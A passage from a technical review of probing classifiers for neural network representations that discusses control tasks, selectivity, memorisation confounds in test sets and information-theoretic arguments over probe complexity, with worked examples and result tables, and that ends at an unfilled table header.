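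The linear probes were clearly better at singular proper nouns (tagged NNP). The MLPs often gave the plural tag (NNPS) to names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." and the company name *Dataproducts*. Hewitt and Liang suggest that an MLP can combine signs that a word is plural with signs that it is a name, and so learn a distinction of its own. If a linear probe is less able to do this, its output more faithfully reflects what the network encodes.

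Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that more complex probes are more accurate overall, so researchers who use selective probes will misinterpret networks more often. In their view, a better probe would be the remedy for the NNPS errors.

Neither argument is convincing as it stands. The MLP's overall advantage in tagging is 0.1 points, and a probe can miss the corpus's tag while still reflecting what the network encodes. *Systems*, for example, is plural in form. If ELMo represents it as a plural word in a name, a probe that predicts NNPS (plural proper noun) matches the representation and departs only from the annotators' convention.

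Hewitt and Liang's explanation needs an extra assumption, because a linear probe can also combine the two signs. Let p be 1 for a plural word and −1 for a singular one, and let q be 1 for a name and −1 for a common noun. If a linear function of the vector gives p and another gives q, a linear probe can use these scores:

| Tag | Score |
|---|---|
| Singular common noun | −p − q |
| Plural common noun | p − q |
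| Singular proper noun | q − p |
| Plural proper noun | p + q |

In all four cases the right tag scores 2 and the others score 0 or less. The MLP would have a special advantage only under some further condition, such as ELMo encoding one of the signs non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang offer their account as a hypothesis, and Pimentel and colleagues rely on overall accuracy in their reply and don't test the hypothesis.

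A similar disagreement concerns ELMo's second layer, which beats the untrained baseline with a linear probe but not with MLP-1. Pimentel and colleagues again recommend a more complex probe, although switching to one removed ELMo's advantage in these figures. They add that the linear probe's result shows only that the information may be more accessible in ELMo. The underlying disagreement is about whether a probe should measure accessibility at all.

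### How much the network contributes to a control score

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe can learn. The probe does have to learn which random label goes with each word, but the network's vector almost always identifies the word. Anyone with the list of labels could therefore recover almost every control label from the vectors, so the control task score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

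Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this problem when they tried to do without a separate probe. They used GPT-2, a transformer language model with 12 layers, and added one symbol per tag to its vocabulary. To tag the word *brand* in a sentence, they gave GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the word *brand* and an end marker. They took as its answer the symbol to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability of coming next. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a *prefix*, 200 artificial tokens placed before the text to steer the network towards the right answer.

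They compared this method with two ordinary probes, logistic regression and an MLP with 512 hidden units, and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Each cell gives tagging accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity.

| Method | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 / 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 / 5.48 |
| MLP | 94.01 / 69.58 / 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 / 2.18 |
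| Logistic regression | 89.56 / 48.75 / 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 / 3.08 |

Prompting looks excellent when the baseline is a random network, but the worst of the three methods when the baseline is a control task. It was the most accurate method on the pretrained network, and on the random one it barely beat the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. On three of the four other tasks, its score on the random network exactly matched such guessing. On the control task, however, it learned 74.48% of the arbitrary labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task.

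Li and colleagues conclude that the control task is at fault. They argue that if control accuracy depended only on the probe, a probe should learn the labels equally well from any representation. But all three methods did much worse on the random network.

Their premise is right, but it does not rule out that prompting learns the task itself. A prefix works inside GPT-2 and can use whatever GPT-2 has learned to compute, while a random network has no learned computations for it to use. The low score there is good evidence that the prefix can learn little by itself, but a prefix combined with a trained network evidently can learn a lot, including arbitrary labels for most words. Li and colleagues consider a similar explanation, noting that prefixes can act like adapters (small trainable modules inside a network's layers), but leave the question to further study.

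The two papers also use different "untrained" baselines. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values, and control accuracy fell. Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and control accuracy was higher than on ELMo itself. The results probably differ because the trained vectors kept words easy to identify.

Selectivity is also misleading on the random network, where prompting has the highest value, 5.48, although it learned almost nothing. The most common real tag covers 12.58% of the test tokens and the most common control label only 6.58%, so always guessing the most common label would give a selectivity of 6.00. Selectivity alone doesn't reveal this, which is a good reason to report both accuracies and the score from guessing on each task.

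### Test sets that reward memorising

A researcher can also remove the test items on which memorising helps, instead of measuring how much a probe can memorise. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) does this for edge probing, a widely used family of tests. An edge probe receives the vectors for one or two words or phrases and predicts a label, such as the type of a named entity or the grammatical relation between two words.

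They examined 17 datasets covering ten tasks and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. For example, if "Google" has only the label *organisation* in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test without using any information from the sentence. By their count, a probe could solve 97.1% of test items by memorising for tagging on the Penn Treebank and 86.9% for named entities in the CoNLL-2003 dataset, but only 3.4% for relations between nouns in a SemEval dataset.

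The 97.1% figure for tagging is probably too high. Assigning each word its most frequent tag labels about 90% of tokens correctly, while 97.1% is almost exactly the share of tokens whose word type occurs in training. The count therefore seems to include repeated words even when their tags vary.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then tested the same trained probes on the remaining items only. They used the transformers BERT and RoBERTa, along with copies with random weights. The table gives the results for BERT on the Penn Treebank, in per cent. The scores for the full test set were calculated from the percentage drops they report.

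| Probe | Full test, pretrained | Full test, random | Filtered test, pretrained | Filtered test, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| MLP | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |

Filtering widened the gap between the pretrained and random networks from about 31 points to 59 with the linear probe, and from 14 to 35 with the MLP. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random networks lost a larger share of their accuracy than the pretrained ones. Most of the exceptions were datasets with few repeated items. A different kind of exception was the task of predicting whether two words are grammatically linked. On the Penn Treebank version of that task, a linear probe still scored 63.9% on RoBERTa and 64.2% on its random copy after filtering.

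Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that when random networks score almost as well as trained ones, the test set is largely the cause. Their results support this for tagging and named entities. The results also strengthen the case for simple probes, since an ordinary linear classifier was enough to reveal a large difference between trained and random networks on most tasks once the repeated items were removed.

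However, filtering leaves only about 1,600 of the 56,684 test tokens in the Penn Treebank. Words that never occur in a large training set are unusual, so a probe's accuracy on them may not predict its accuracy on ordinary text. Filtering also does not remove every shortcut. The MLP still tagged 48.8% of the remaining tokens correctly from a random network's representations, perhaps by using neighbouring words or familiar parts of words.

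### Labels for words and labels for examples

Some researchers who cite Hewitt and Liang draw a new control label for each example instead of one for each word type. This stops the control from measuring memorisation.

To see why, take a test example with vector h. Suppose the researcher draws its control label C from K possible labels, with probabilities q(1), …, q(K), and draws it independently of everything else. The trained probe predicts some label g(h). Its training data influence this prediction but contain no information about C, so the probability that the prediction is right is

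P(g(h) = C) = Σₖ P(g(h) = k) × q(k)

If all labels are equally likely, each q(k) is 1/K and the sum is 1/K for every possible probe, however large. If some labels are more common than others, the sum is at most the largest q(k), which a probe achieves by always predicting that label. With equally likely labels, then,

expected selectivity = accuracy − 1/K

This subtracts the same constant from every probe's score, so ranking probes by selectivity is the same as ranking them by accuracy.

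The argument does not apply to Hewitt and Liang's design, where a word seen in training keeps its control label in the test data. In general, random labels can measure memorisation only if groups of examples share a label and the same groups occur in the training and test data. The groups can be words or anything else a probe might recognise.

| Control labels | What training teaches the probe about the test labels | What a high control score means |
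|---|---|---|
| One random label per word type, with the same words in training and test | The label of each word it has seen | The probe can identify words and memorise their labels |
| One random label per word type, with different words in training and test | Nothing | Test data have probably leaked into training |
| One random label per example | Nothing | Test data have probably leaked into training |
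| One random label per group, such as a position in the text | The label of each group | The probe can identify the group and memorise its label |
| Real labels shuffled within each group | How common each label is in each group | The group by itself predicts the real label |

*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) uses one label per example. It studies models that answer questions about images after generating a few *latent tokens*, which are vectors the model feeds back into itself. To find where the answer becomes readable, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct letter, A to D, from either the latent or the later state that produces the answer. Across five versions of the model, probes scored 48.7–69.1% on the later state and 32.5–41.9% on the latent.

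As a control task, they assigned each of the 191 questions a random letter. They report selectivity above 25 points for every version at the later state, and below 10 points at the latent. They take the first result as evidence that the probe's capacity does not explain its accuracy. But questions share a letter only by chance, so the expected control score is 25% for any probe, whatever its capacity.

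The reported selectivities also fit poorly with that expectation. If the control score were 25%, selectivity would be 23.7 points for the weakest probe on the later state and 16.9 for the best probe on the latent. With only 191 questions, a control score will typically differ from 25% by about three points. That could explain the first discrepancy, but the second would require a control score above 31.9%.

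The 25% baseline is also too low, because the correct answer was A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always guessing A scores 37.2%. The weakest probe on the later state beats this by only 11.5 points, and four of the five probes on the latent fall below it. The control could have accounted for this imbalance if Zhang and colleagues had drawn the random letters in proportion to the real ones, as Hewitt and Liang did with tags. Their main comparison is unaffected because it is between two positions in the same model, so any constant baseline cancels out.

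Assigning each example its own random label is still useful for finding mistakes. If a control probe scores well above chance, the training data probably contains copies of test items with their labels. Accuracy on the training data also shows how many random labels a probe can fit, and researchers have used it to measure a probe's complexity.

### Test sets made of new words

A control with one label per word becomes equally uninformative if the test words never occur in training. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues leave out control tasks for this reason in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). They asked whether language models that miscount the letters in a word still represent the correct count. For each letter, they trained linear probes to predict how often it occurs in a word, such as the number of *i*'s in *distribution*, and tested them on words outside the training set.

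They are right that the usual control would add nothing here, but their claim that memorisation is "structurally impossible" is too strong. Language models split long words into pieces, and the same piece can occur in many words. If *ness* is one of these pieces, a probe could memorise that words ending in it contain at least two *s*'s and apply this to words it has never seen. Different forms of a word cause a similar problem, since *distribution* and *distributions* count as different words but contain the same number of *i*'s.

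Datta and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment on individual pieces, with different pieces in training and test, which rules out the first of these shortcuts. For whole words, a control could give the same random label to all words that end in the same piece. The test words would still be new, but many of their pieces would not be, so the control score would again measure something the probe could have memorised.

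The experiments by Wang and colleagues on word statistics illustrate how much a control can miss when it uses the wrong groups. One of their probes predicted a token's probability given the two tokens before it. Every three-token sequence in the test was new, which made the control uninformative. But the researchers had kept only test sequences whose last token and first two tokens had both occurred in training, so a probe could learn which final tokens are common in general and apply this to new sequences.

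Their other results suggest that such information matters a lot. On the Pythia-1B model, the best probe explained 76% of the variation in these probabilities. When probes had to predict only the part of the probability that depends on the first of the three tokens, the best one explained 18%. A control with one random value per final token would help show how much of the higher score a probe could get by memorising final tokens.

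### Controls for a known confound

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* matches its controls better to the shortcut they are meant to detect. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and both controls group states by position. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

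| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Real labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The two controls measure different things. The scores of about 0.6 show that a probe can recognise a state's position well enough to learn arbitrary labels for it. The lower scores in the last column show that position is not very useful for predicting real success. Selectivity for word types measures only how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels.

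The second control also has a limitation. Each question has only one chain of reasoning, so the states at a given position all come from different questions. Shuffling their labels removes both the link between a state and its success and any difference between easy and hard questions. The researchers kept all the states from a question together when they split the data, so a probe could not memorise individual questions. It could still learn what easy questions have in common, and then beat both controls without being able to tell a good state from a bad one within the same chain. To test for this, one could shuffle the labels among the states of each question, which would preserve the question's own success rate.

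For each question, the researchers also averaged the successful states and the failed states separately, then turned the model's last state before a direct answer towards one of the two averages. Llama answered 80% of questions correctly with the successful average and 9% with the failed one, compared with 46% without the change. Both averages come from the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference.

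Shuffling real labels within a group would also address the objection from Pimentel and colleagues that control tasks remove ambiguity. A researcher could shuffle the real tags among all the tokens of *blind* in a corpus, then do the same for every other word. *Blind* would still be an adjective in some places and a verb in others, but the sentence would no longer determine which. The best strategy would be to predict each word's most frequent tag, which is right for about 90% of tokens in the Penn Treebank.

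This control would not replace Hewitt and Liang's, because it keeps the real similarities between words. A probe could do well on it by learning what nouns have in common, without memorising each noun. But it would give a more natural baseline for the tagging score. A linear probe's 97.2% on ELMo's first layer is about seven points above what word types alone can provide, and most of that gap must come from context. It would still be unclear whether ELMo had already used the context to work out the tag, or the probe learned to do so from traces of the neighbouring words.

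## Mutual information and the case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel and colleagues use information theory to argue for the most accurate probe. They define probing as estimating how much information a vector contains about the tag, and no probe can create information by learning. But the same definition implies that an untrained network's vectors contain as much information about grammar as a trained network's.

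### Entropy, mutual information and cross-entropy

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If p(t) is the share of tokens with tag t, the *entropy* of the tag T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Suppose a corpus contains only nouns and verbs, in equal numbers. The entropy is then 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose also that the representation R has only two possible values, a and b, which are equally common. When R is a, the word is a noun 90% of the time, and when R is b, it is a verb 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R is the *conditional entropy*:

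H(T|R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

The *mutual information* between T and R is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

This calculation uses the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice. A probe estimates its own probabilities, q(t|r), and its *cross-entropy* is the average of −log₂ q for the correct tag. Most probes minimise this loss in training. The table compares four probes on the example. They all choose the more likely tag every time, but with different degrees of confidence.

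| Probability given to the likelier tag | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | H(T) minus cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 1.329 | −0.329 |

Only the probe with the true probabilities recovers the full 0.531 bits. The most confident probe does worse than a 50–50 guess that ignores R, although its accuracy is still 90%.

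### The argument for the best probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Researchers probe to find out how much information R contains about T, and the natural measure of this is I(T;R).
2. Any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on I(T;R).
3. A probe with a lower cross-entropy gives a higher bound, which is closer to the true value.
4. Researchers should therefore use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is.

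The bound comes from splitting the cross-entropy, written H_q(T|R), into two parts. Let E stand for the average over the true distribution of tokens:

H_q(T|R) = E[−log₂ q(t|r)]
= E[−log₂ p(t|r)] + E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))]
= H(T|R) + KL

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match. The cross-entropy therefore can't be lower than H(T|R), and

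I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

The gap between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence, which is 0.168 bits for the probe that gives the likelier tag a probability of 0.7.

A probe can therefore miss information that R contains about the tag, but it can't find information that R lacks. If R were independent of the tag, no probe, however large, could have a true cross-entropy below H(T). Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task from R only if R contains information about the tag.

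The bound applies to the cross-entropy on the true distribution, so researchers have to estimate it on text that the probe was not trained on. A large probe can reach a cross-entropy near zero on its training data even if the labels are random, which would wrongly suggest that the representation contains information about them. With that precaution, the second and third premises follow from the mathematics, while the first is a claim about what researchers want to know.

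### Equal information in trained and untrained networks

The *data processing inequality*, which Alain and Bengio used to explain what linear probes measure, has the following form for any function f:

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;f(R))

Anyone who has R can compute f(R), so f(R) can't reveal anything about T that R does not. In the example above, a function that maps a and b to the same value would reduce the information from 0.531 bits to zero.

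Now let S be a sentence together with the position of the word to be tagged, and assume that no two different sentences or positions produce the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues then apply the inequality twice:

- The network computes R from S, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R).
- Each vector comes from only one S, so some function recovers S from R, and I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S).

The vector therefore contains exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence does. This is the lossless-encoding problem again, except that the function that recovers the sentence only has to exist, whether or not a probe can learn it.

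In decoder-only transformers, the equality holds for the last vector or for the whole sequence, but not for every word's vector. As Nikolaou and colleagues note, the state at each position in these networks depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The blind fell" and "the blind man fell" therefore produce the same vector at *blind*, although the word is a noun in the first and an adjective in the second. ELMo and BERT use context from both sides, so the equality holds for each of their word vectors.

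The argument also applies to untrained transformers. The uniqueness theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers transformers with random starting weights, so a transformer's last vector has the same mutual information with any property of the text before and after training. The text, encrypted with a fixed key, also has the same mutual information with that property.

The equality of I(T;R) and I(T;S) creates a problem for the best-probe argument. The cross-entropy of an ordinary tagger that reads plain text also gives a valid bound on I(T;R), and a good tagger may give a tighter bound than any probe. Someone who followed the four steps strictly could estimate how much ELMo encodes about parts of speech without running ELMo.

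Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in a network's vectors is "nonsensical", and that researchers with a perfect probe would learn about language and not about the network. But one can instead reject the first premise. Researchers probe to learn about the network, and mutual information can't help them do that, so it is the wrong measure.

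The experiments fit better with rejecting the premise. When trained on little data, Zhang and Bowman's probes did much better on their best trained network than on an untrained one. If both networks' vectors are unique, they have the same mutual information with the tags, and the whole gap comes from how well the probes fitted the data. Yet the gap is evidence of something training did to the network.

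Mutual information can also be high for labels that a network never learned. In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, each word has a label that was drawn at random after ELMo's training had ended. ELMo's vectors still contain nearly complete information about these labels, because the vectors identify the word and the word determines the label.

Pimentel and Cotterell, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, later revised its position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They point out that mutual information assumes knowledge of the true probabilities and describes only the limit of unlimited data, where pretrained networks would be pointless because one could learn any task from the text itself. They replace mutual information with a measure that depends on how much data the probe has seen, one of several attempts to formalise ease of extraction.

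The data processing inequality also matters less in practice when data is limited. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves, for a particular classification setting, that with any finite number of training examples, some processing step improves the classifier. The step can make the class easier to learn even though it can't add information about the class.

Ordinary probes, like mutual information, can fail to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to predict chemical properties from the vectors of a network that designs molecules. On 32,054 molecules, the scores for an untrained copy of the network were within 0.036 of those for the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness, the two scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Training had changed the network, since only the trained copy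 could generate good molecules, and the paper concludes that its probes were insensitive to that change. A more powerful probe would not have helped if each molecule had a unique vector in both copies, because a perfect probe would then score the same on both.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes researchers as still divided over whether to use minimal probes or the most expressive ones, and treats its own measurements as relative to the decoder used.

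### Uniqueness at finite precision

The equal-information result depends on the assumption that every vector is unique. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar assumption in its argument about alignment maps. Pimentel and colleagues defend their assumption by noting that vectors fill a continuous space, and set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic in a footnote. A computer can store only finitely many different vectors, so their defence does not strictly apply to real networks. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses the same kind of counting argument to prove that a transformer with limited precision can produce only finitely many outputs from prompts of a fixed length.

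A vector of 1,024 numbers with 32 bits each has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values, enough for every sentence of ordinary length to have a different one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are more possible texts than vectors only once the texts are longer than about 2,100 words. A network could still map two shorter texts to the same vector.

Experiments suggest that different prompts rarely produce the same vector. Besides comparing 100,000 prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs of the resulting prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and found no two vectors that were the same.

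Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested the effect of precision. He ran Llama 3 and Qwen models in a 16-bit number format on prompts drawn from 100,000 texts and found no collisions. There were still none when he rounded the stored vectors to 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in its deeper layers.

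He also derived a condition under which rounding is harmless. Suppose the closest two vectors are a distance m apart, each has d numbers, and the rounding step is δ. Rounding moves each number by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors can't meet if each moves less than half the distance between them, which gives

δ < m/√d

For this Llama model, d is 4,096, so any step smaller than m/64 is safe. Larger steps may or may not cause collisions.

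Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even when they reduced a network's *weights* to 4 bits. This is consistent with von Strauss's result, which came from rounding the vectors themselves, because a network with rounded weights can still produce finely graded vectors.

Repetitive text is a harder case. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that, if the effect of positional information fades with distance, repeating the last token of a long enough sequence changes the final vector by an arbitrarily small amount. They measured this in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in a string and comparing the vectors before and after adding another 1. At a length of about 50, the difference was near the limit of machine precision. The vectors for strings of varied digits stayed distinct at greater lengths. When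 the model had to copy a string of 1s instead, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

For tagging, a few collisions would hardly matter. A token with a unique vector loses no information. A token that shares its vector can lose at most the entropy of the tag, which is never more than log₂ 45, or 5.49 bits, for 45 tags. The total loss is therefore limited:

I(T;S) − I(T;R) ≤ (share of tokens with a shared vector) × 5.49 bits

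If one token in a thousand shared its vector with another, the loss would be at most 0.0055 bits. There would be no loss if the tokens sharing a vector also had the same tag, as they do in strings of ones. The equal-information result is therefore nearly exact for tagging ordinary text, though it may fail for tasks such as counting repeated symbols.

### Control functions and gain

Where a control task keeps the vectors and replaces the labels, the baseline that Pimentel and colleagues prefer keeps the real labels and removes information from the vectors with a *control function* c. The *gain* is the amount of information about the tag that this removes:

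G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The data processing inequality ensures that the gain is never negative. The gain equals the conditional mutual information I(T;R|c(R)), which is the information about T that R provides beyond c(R).

Their control function c replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for its word type. In principle, c recovers the word from the contextual vector, but in practice the researcher looks the word up. *Blind* then has the same vector in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", so a probe can learn only how often the word is an adjective or a verb. The gain measures how much information the context adds.

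They used two kinds of fixed vector, one-hot and fastText. A one-hot vector has a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word it represents and 0 for all others, so it encodes only the word's identity. FastText learns its vectors from large amounts of text and gives similar vectors to words with similar uses or spellings.

The gain has the same problem as mutual information. If W is the word type and the probes are perfect, then

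G = I(T;S) − I(T;W) = I(T;S|W)

This is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's tag once the word itself is known. It is a property of the language, so it would be the same for an untrained network with unique vectors.

### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated these quantities for multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages, using two tasks. The first was tagging words with a simplified set of 13 to 16 tags, depending on the language. The second was using the vectors of a word and its head to label the grammatical relation between them, such as subject or object.

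Following their own advice, they used MLPs of varying depth and size. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings, picked the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. The table gives the results in bits. The percentages give the gain over fastText as a share of H(T), the uncertainty about the label before the probe receives any vector.

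| Language | Training tokens for tagging | Tag uncertainty left with BERT | Tag uncertainty left with fastText | Gain, tagging | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
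| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

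BERT beat fastText on tagging in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, where context matters more, it beat fastText in all eleven, with the largest gain in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word itself supplies most of the information needed for tagging, which makes tagging a poor test of what a network encodes about context. The success of the most-frequent-tag table in English supports this.

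They also conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information than a simple word-level baseline. The results for one-hot vectors cast doubt on that figure. A one-hot vector identifies the word completely, so a fastText vector for the same word can't contain more information about its tag. Yet in every language, fastText left less uncertainty about the tag than one-hot vectors did (0.39 bits versus 0.64 in English, and 0.47 versus 1.57 in Tamil).

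These differences arise because a probe can apply what it learns about one fastText vector to similar ones, including those of words it has never seen, whereas it has to learn each one-hot vector separately. In English this effect is 0.25 bits, more than the 0.16 bits by which BERT beat fastText. The differences can't reflect the information in the vectors, so the estimates are evidently sensitive to how easily a probe learns from a representation, even though true mutual information is not.

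The true gain over word types can't exceed H(T|W), the uncertainty about a word's tag when only the word is known. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this limit at 0.06 bits for Czech by counting the tags of each word in the corpus, but BERT's estimated gain over one-hot vectors was 0.25 bits. Counting underestimates the uncertainty when many words are rare, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the corpus has more than a million training tokens, so much of the 0.25 bits is likely the one-hot probe's error.

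### Why estimated gains can be negative or spurious

The true gain is never negative, but five of the estimates in the table clearly are, and the one for Telugu is just below zero. The reason is that the estimated gain is the difference between two cross-entropies, and each includes its own probe's error. Let KL_word be the error of the probe on the fixed word vectors and KL_BERT the error of the probe on BERT's vectors. Then

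estimated gain = [H(T|c(R)) + KL_word] − [H(T|R) + KL_BERT]
= G + KL_word − KL_BERT

The estimated gain is negative whenever KL_BERT exceeds KL_word by more than the true gain. The estimate for Turkish is −0.13 bits, so, leaving aside sampling error, the BERT probe's error must be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's.

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. But training set size alone does not explain the pattern, since the gain was positive in Marathi, with about 3,000 training tokens, and negative in Finnish, with more than 160,000.

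Pimentel and Cotterell give an example of how an extra input can make predictions worse. With two classes, it amounts to predicting one fair coin from another. The coins are independent, so their mutual information is zero. Someone who has seen no data but believes that the coins tend to match predicts a match with probability 2/3. Their cross-entropy is 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who ignores the other coin, so the estimated mutual information is −0.085 bits.

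The same error terms can make the estimated gain positive when the true gain is zero. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) constructs an example. The paper examines whether a classifier's internal routing helps predict if its answer is correct, beyond what its outputs reveal. In the example, the routing is a function of the outputs, so it adds no information. But a logistic probe can't represent the relationship between the outputs and correctness, so the best logistic probe on the outputs makes the same prediction every time. Adding the routing gives the probe the same information in a form it can use, and the estimated gain is about 0.0257 nats, or 0.037 bits.

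The best-probe argument is therefore weaker for gains than for mutual information. Each cross-entropy gives a lower bound on one mutual information, but the difference between the two lower bounds doesn't bound the true gain. A better probe on BERT's vectors raises the estimated gain, and a better probe on the word vectors lowers it. Pimentel and colleagues derive limits on the true gain, but these depend on the two KL terms, which nobody can measure without knowing the true probabilities.

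### A defence of the dichotomy

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same mathematics to defend Hewitt and Liang's question. They rearrange the cross-entropy as

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

H(T) does not depend on the network or the probe. A low cross-entropy can therefore result from high mutual information, meaning that the representation is rich, or from a low KL divergence, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the distinction between these two explanations is valid.

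This is only partly right. KL can't be negative, so a well-fitted probe can't make up for missing information. In the noun–verb example, no probe can reduce the cross-entropy below 0.469 bits. When the cross-entropy is close to zero, the information must be high and the KL low, so the two are not competing explanations.

The dichotomy does apply to *differences* in cross-entropy. When two probes have different cross-entropies on the same representation, I(T;R) is the same for both, so the difference must come from KL. When the same probe design performs differently on two representations, either term could be responsible. But if the vectors of both networks are unique, the equal-information result rules out a difference in I(T;R). Together, the two papers' arguments therefore imply that every difference between such networks comes from KL, that is, from how well the probes fitted.

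A low KL also does not mean that a probe has learned the task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, which is working out the tags from information such as word identity. KL measures only how closely a probe fits the true probabilities. If a network has already separated nouns from verbs, a linear probe may have a low KL without having to work out much.

### Whether selectivity and gain are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their theoretical argument measures selectivity in bits, as the cross-entropy on the control task minus the cross-entropy on the target task. Writing C for the control label, this is

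[H(C) − I(C;R) + KL_control] − [H(T) − I(T;R) + KL_target]

They then assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so I(C;R) is zero. This leaves I(T;R) + KL_control − KL_target, plus a constant. The result looks much like the estimated gain, which also consists of an information term and a difference between two errors.

The assumption is false for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, on which probes scored far above chance. The vector identifies the word and so its control label, which leaves no uncertainty about C once R is given. I(C;R) is equal to H(C), and those two terms cancel:

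cross-entropy difference = KL_control − [H(T) − I(T;R) + KL_target]
= KL_control − KL_target − H(T|R)

Suppose the control cross-entropy is 1 bit and the target cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, of which 0.05 bits is real uncertainty about the tag. Then KL_control is 1, KL_target is 0.15, and the difference between the two cross-entropies is 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.8 bits.

For any one representation, H(T|R) is constant, so ranking probes by this difference ranks them by how much worse they fit the random labels than the real ones. Two networks with unique vectors also have the same H(T|R), so their selectivity in bits can differ only because the probes' errors differ.

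Zhu and Rudzicz similarly assume that control functions produce vectors independent of the original representation. But the functions Pimentel and colleagues used preserve the word type, and therefore most of the information about the tag. In English, the fastText probe reduced uncertainty about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

The experiments do not show equivalence either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them once by selectivity and once by gain. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship.

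| Rankings compared | English | French | Spanish |
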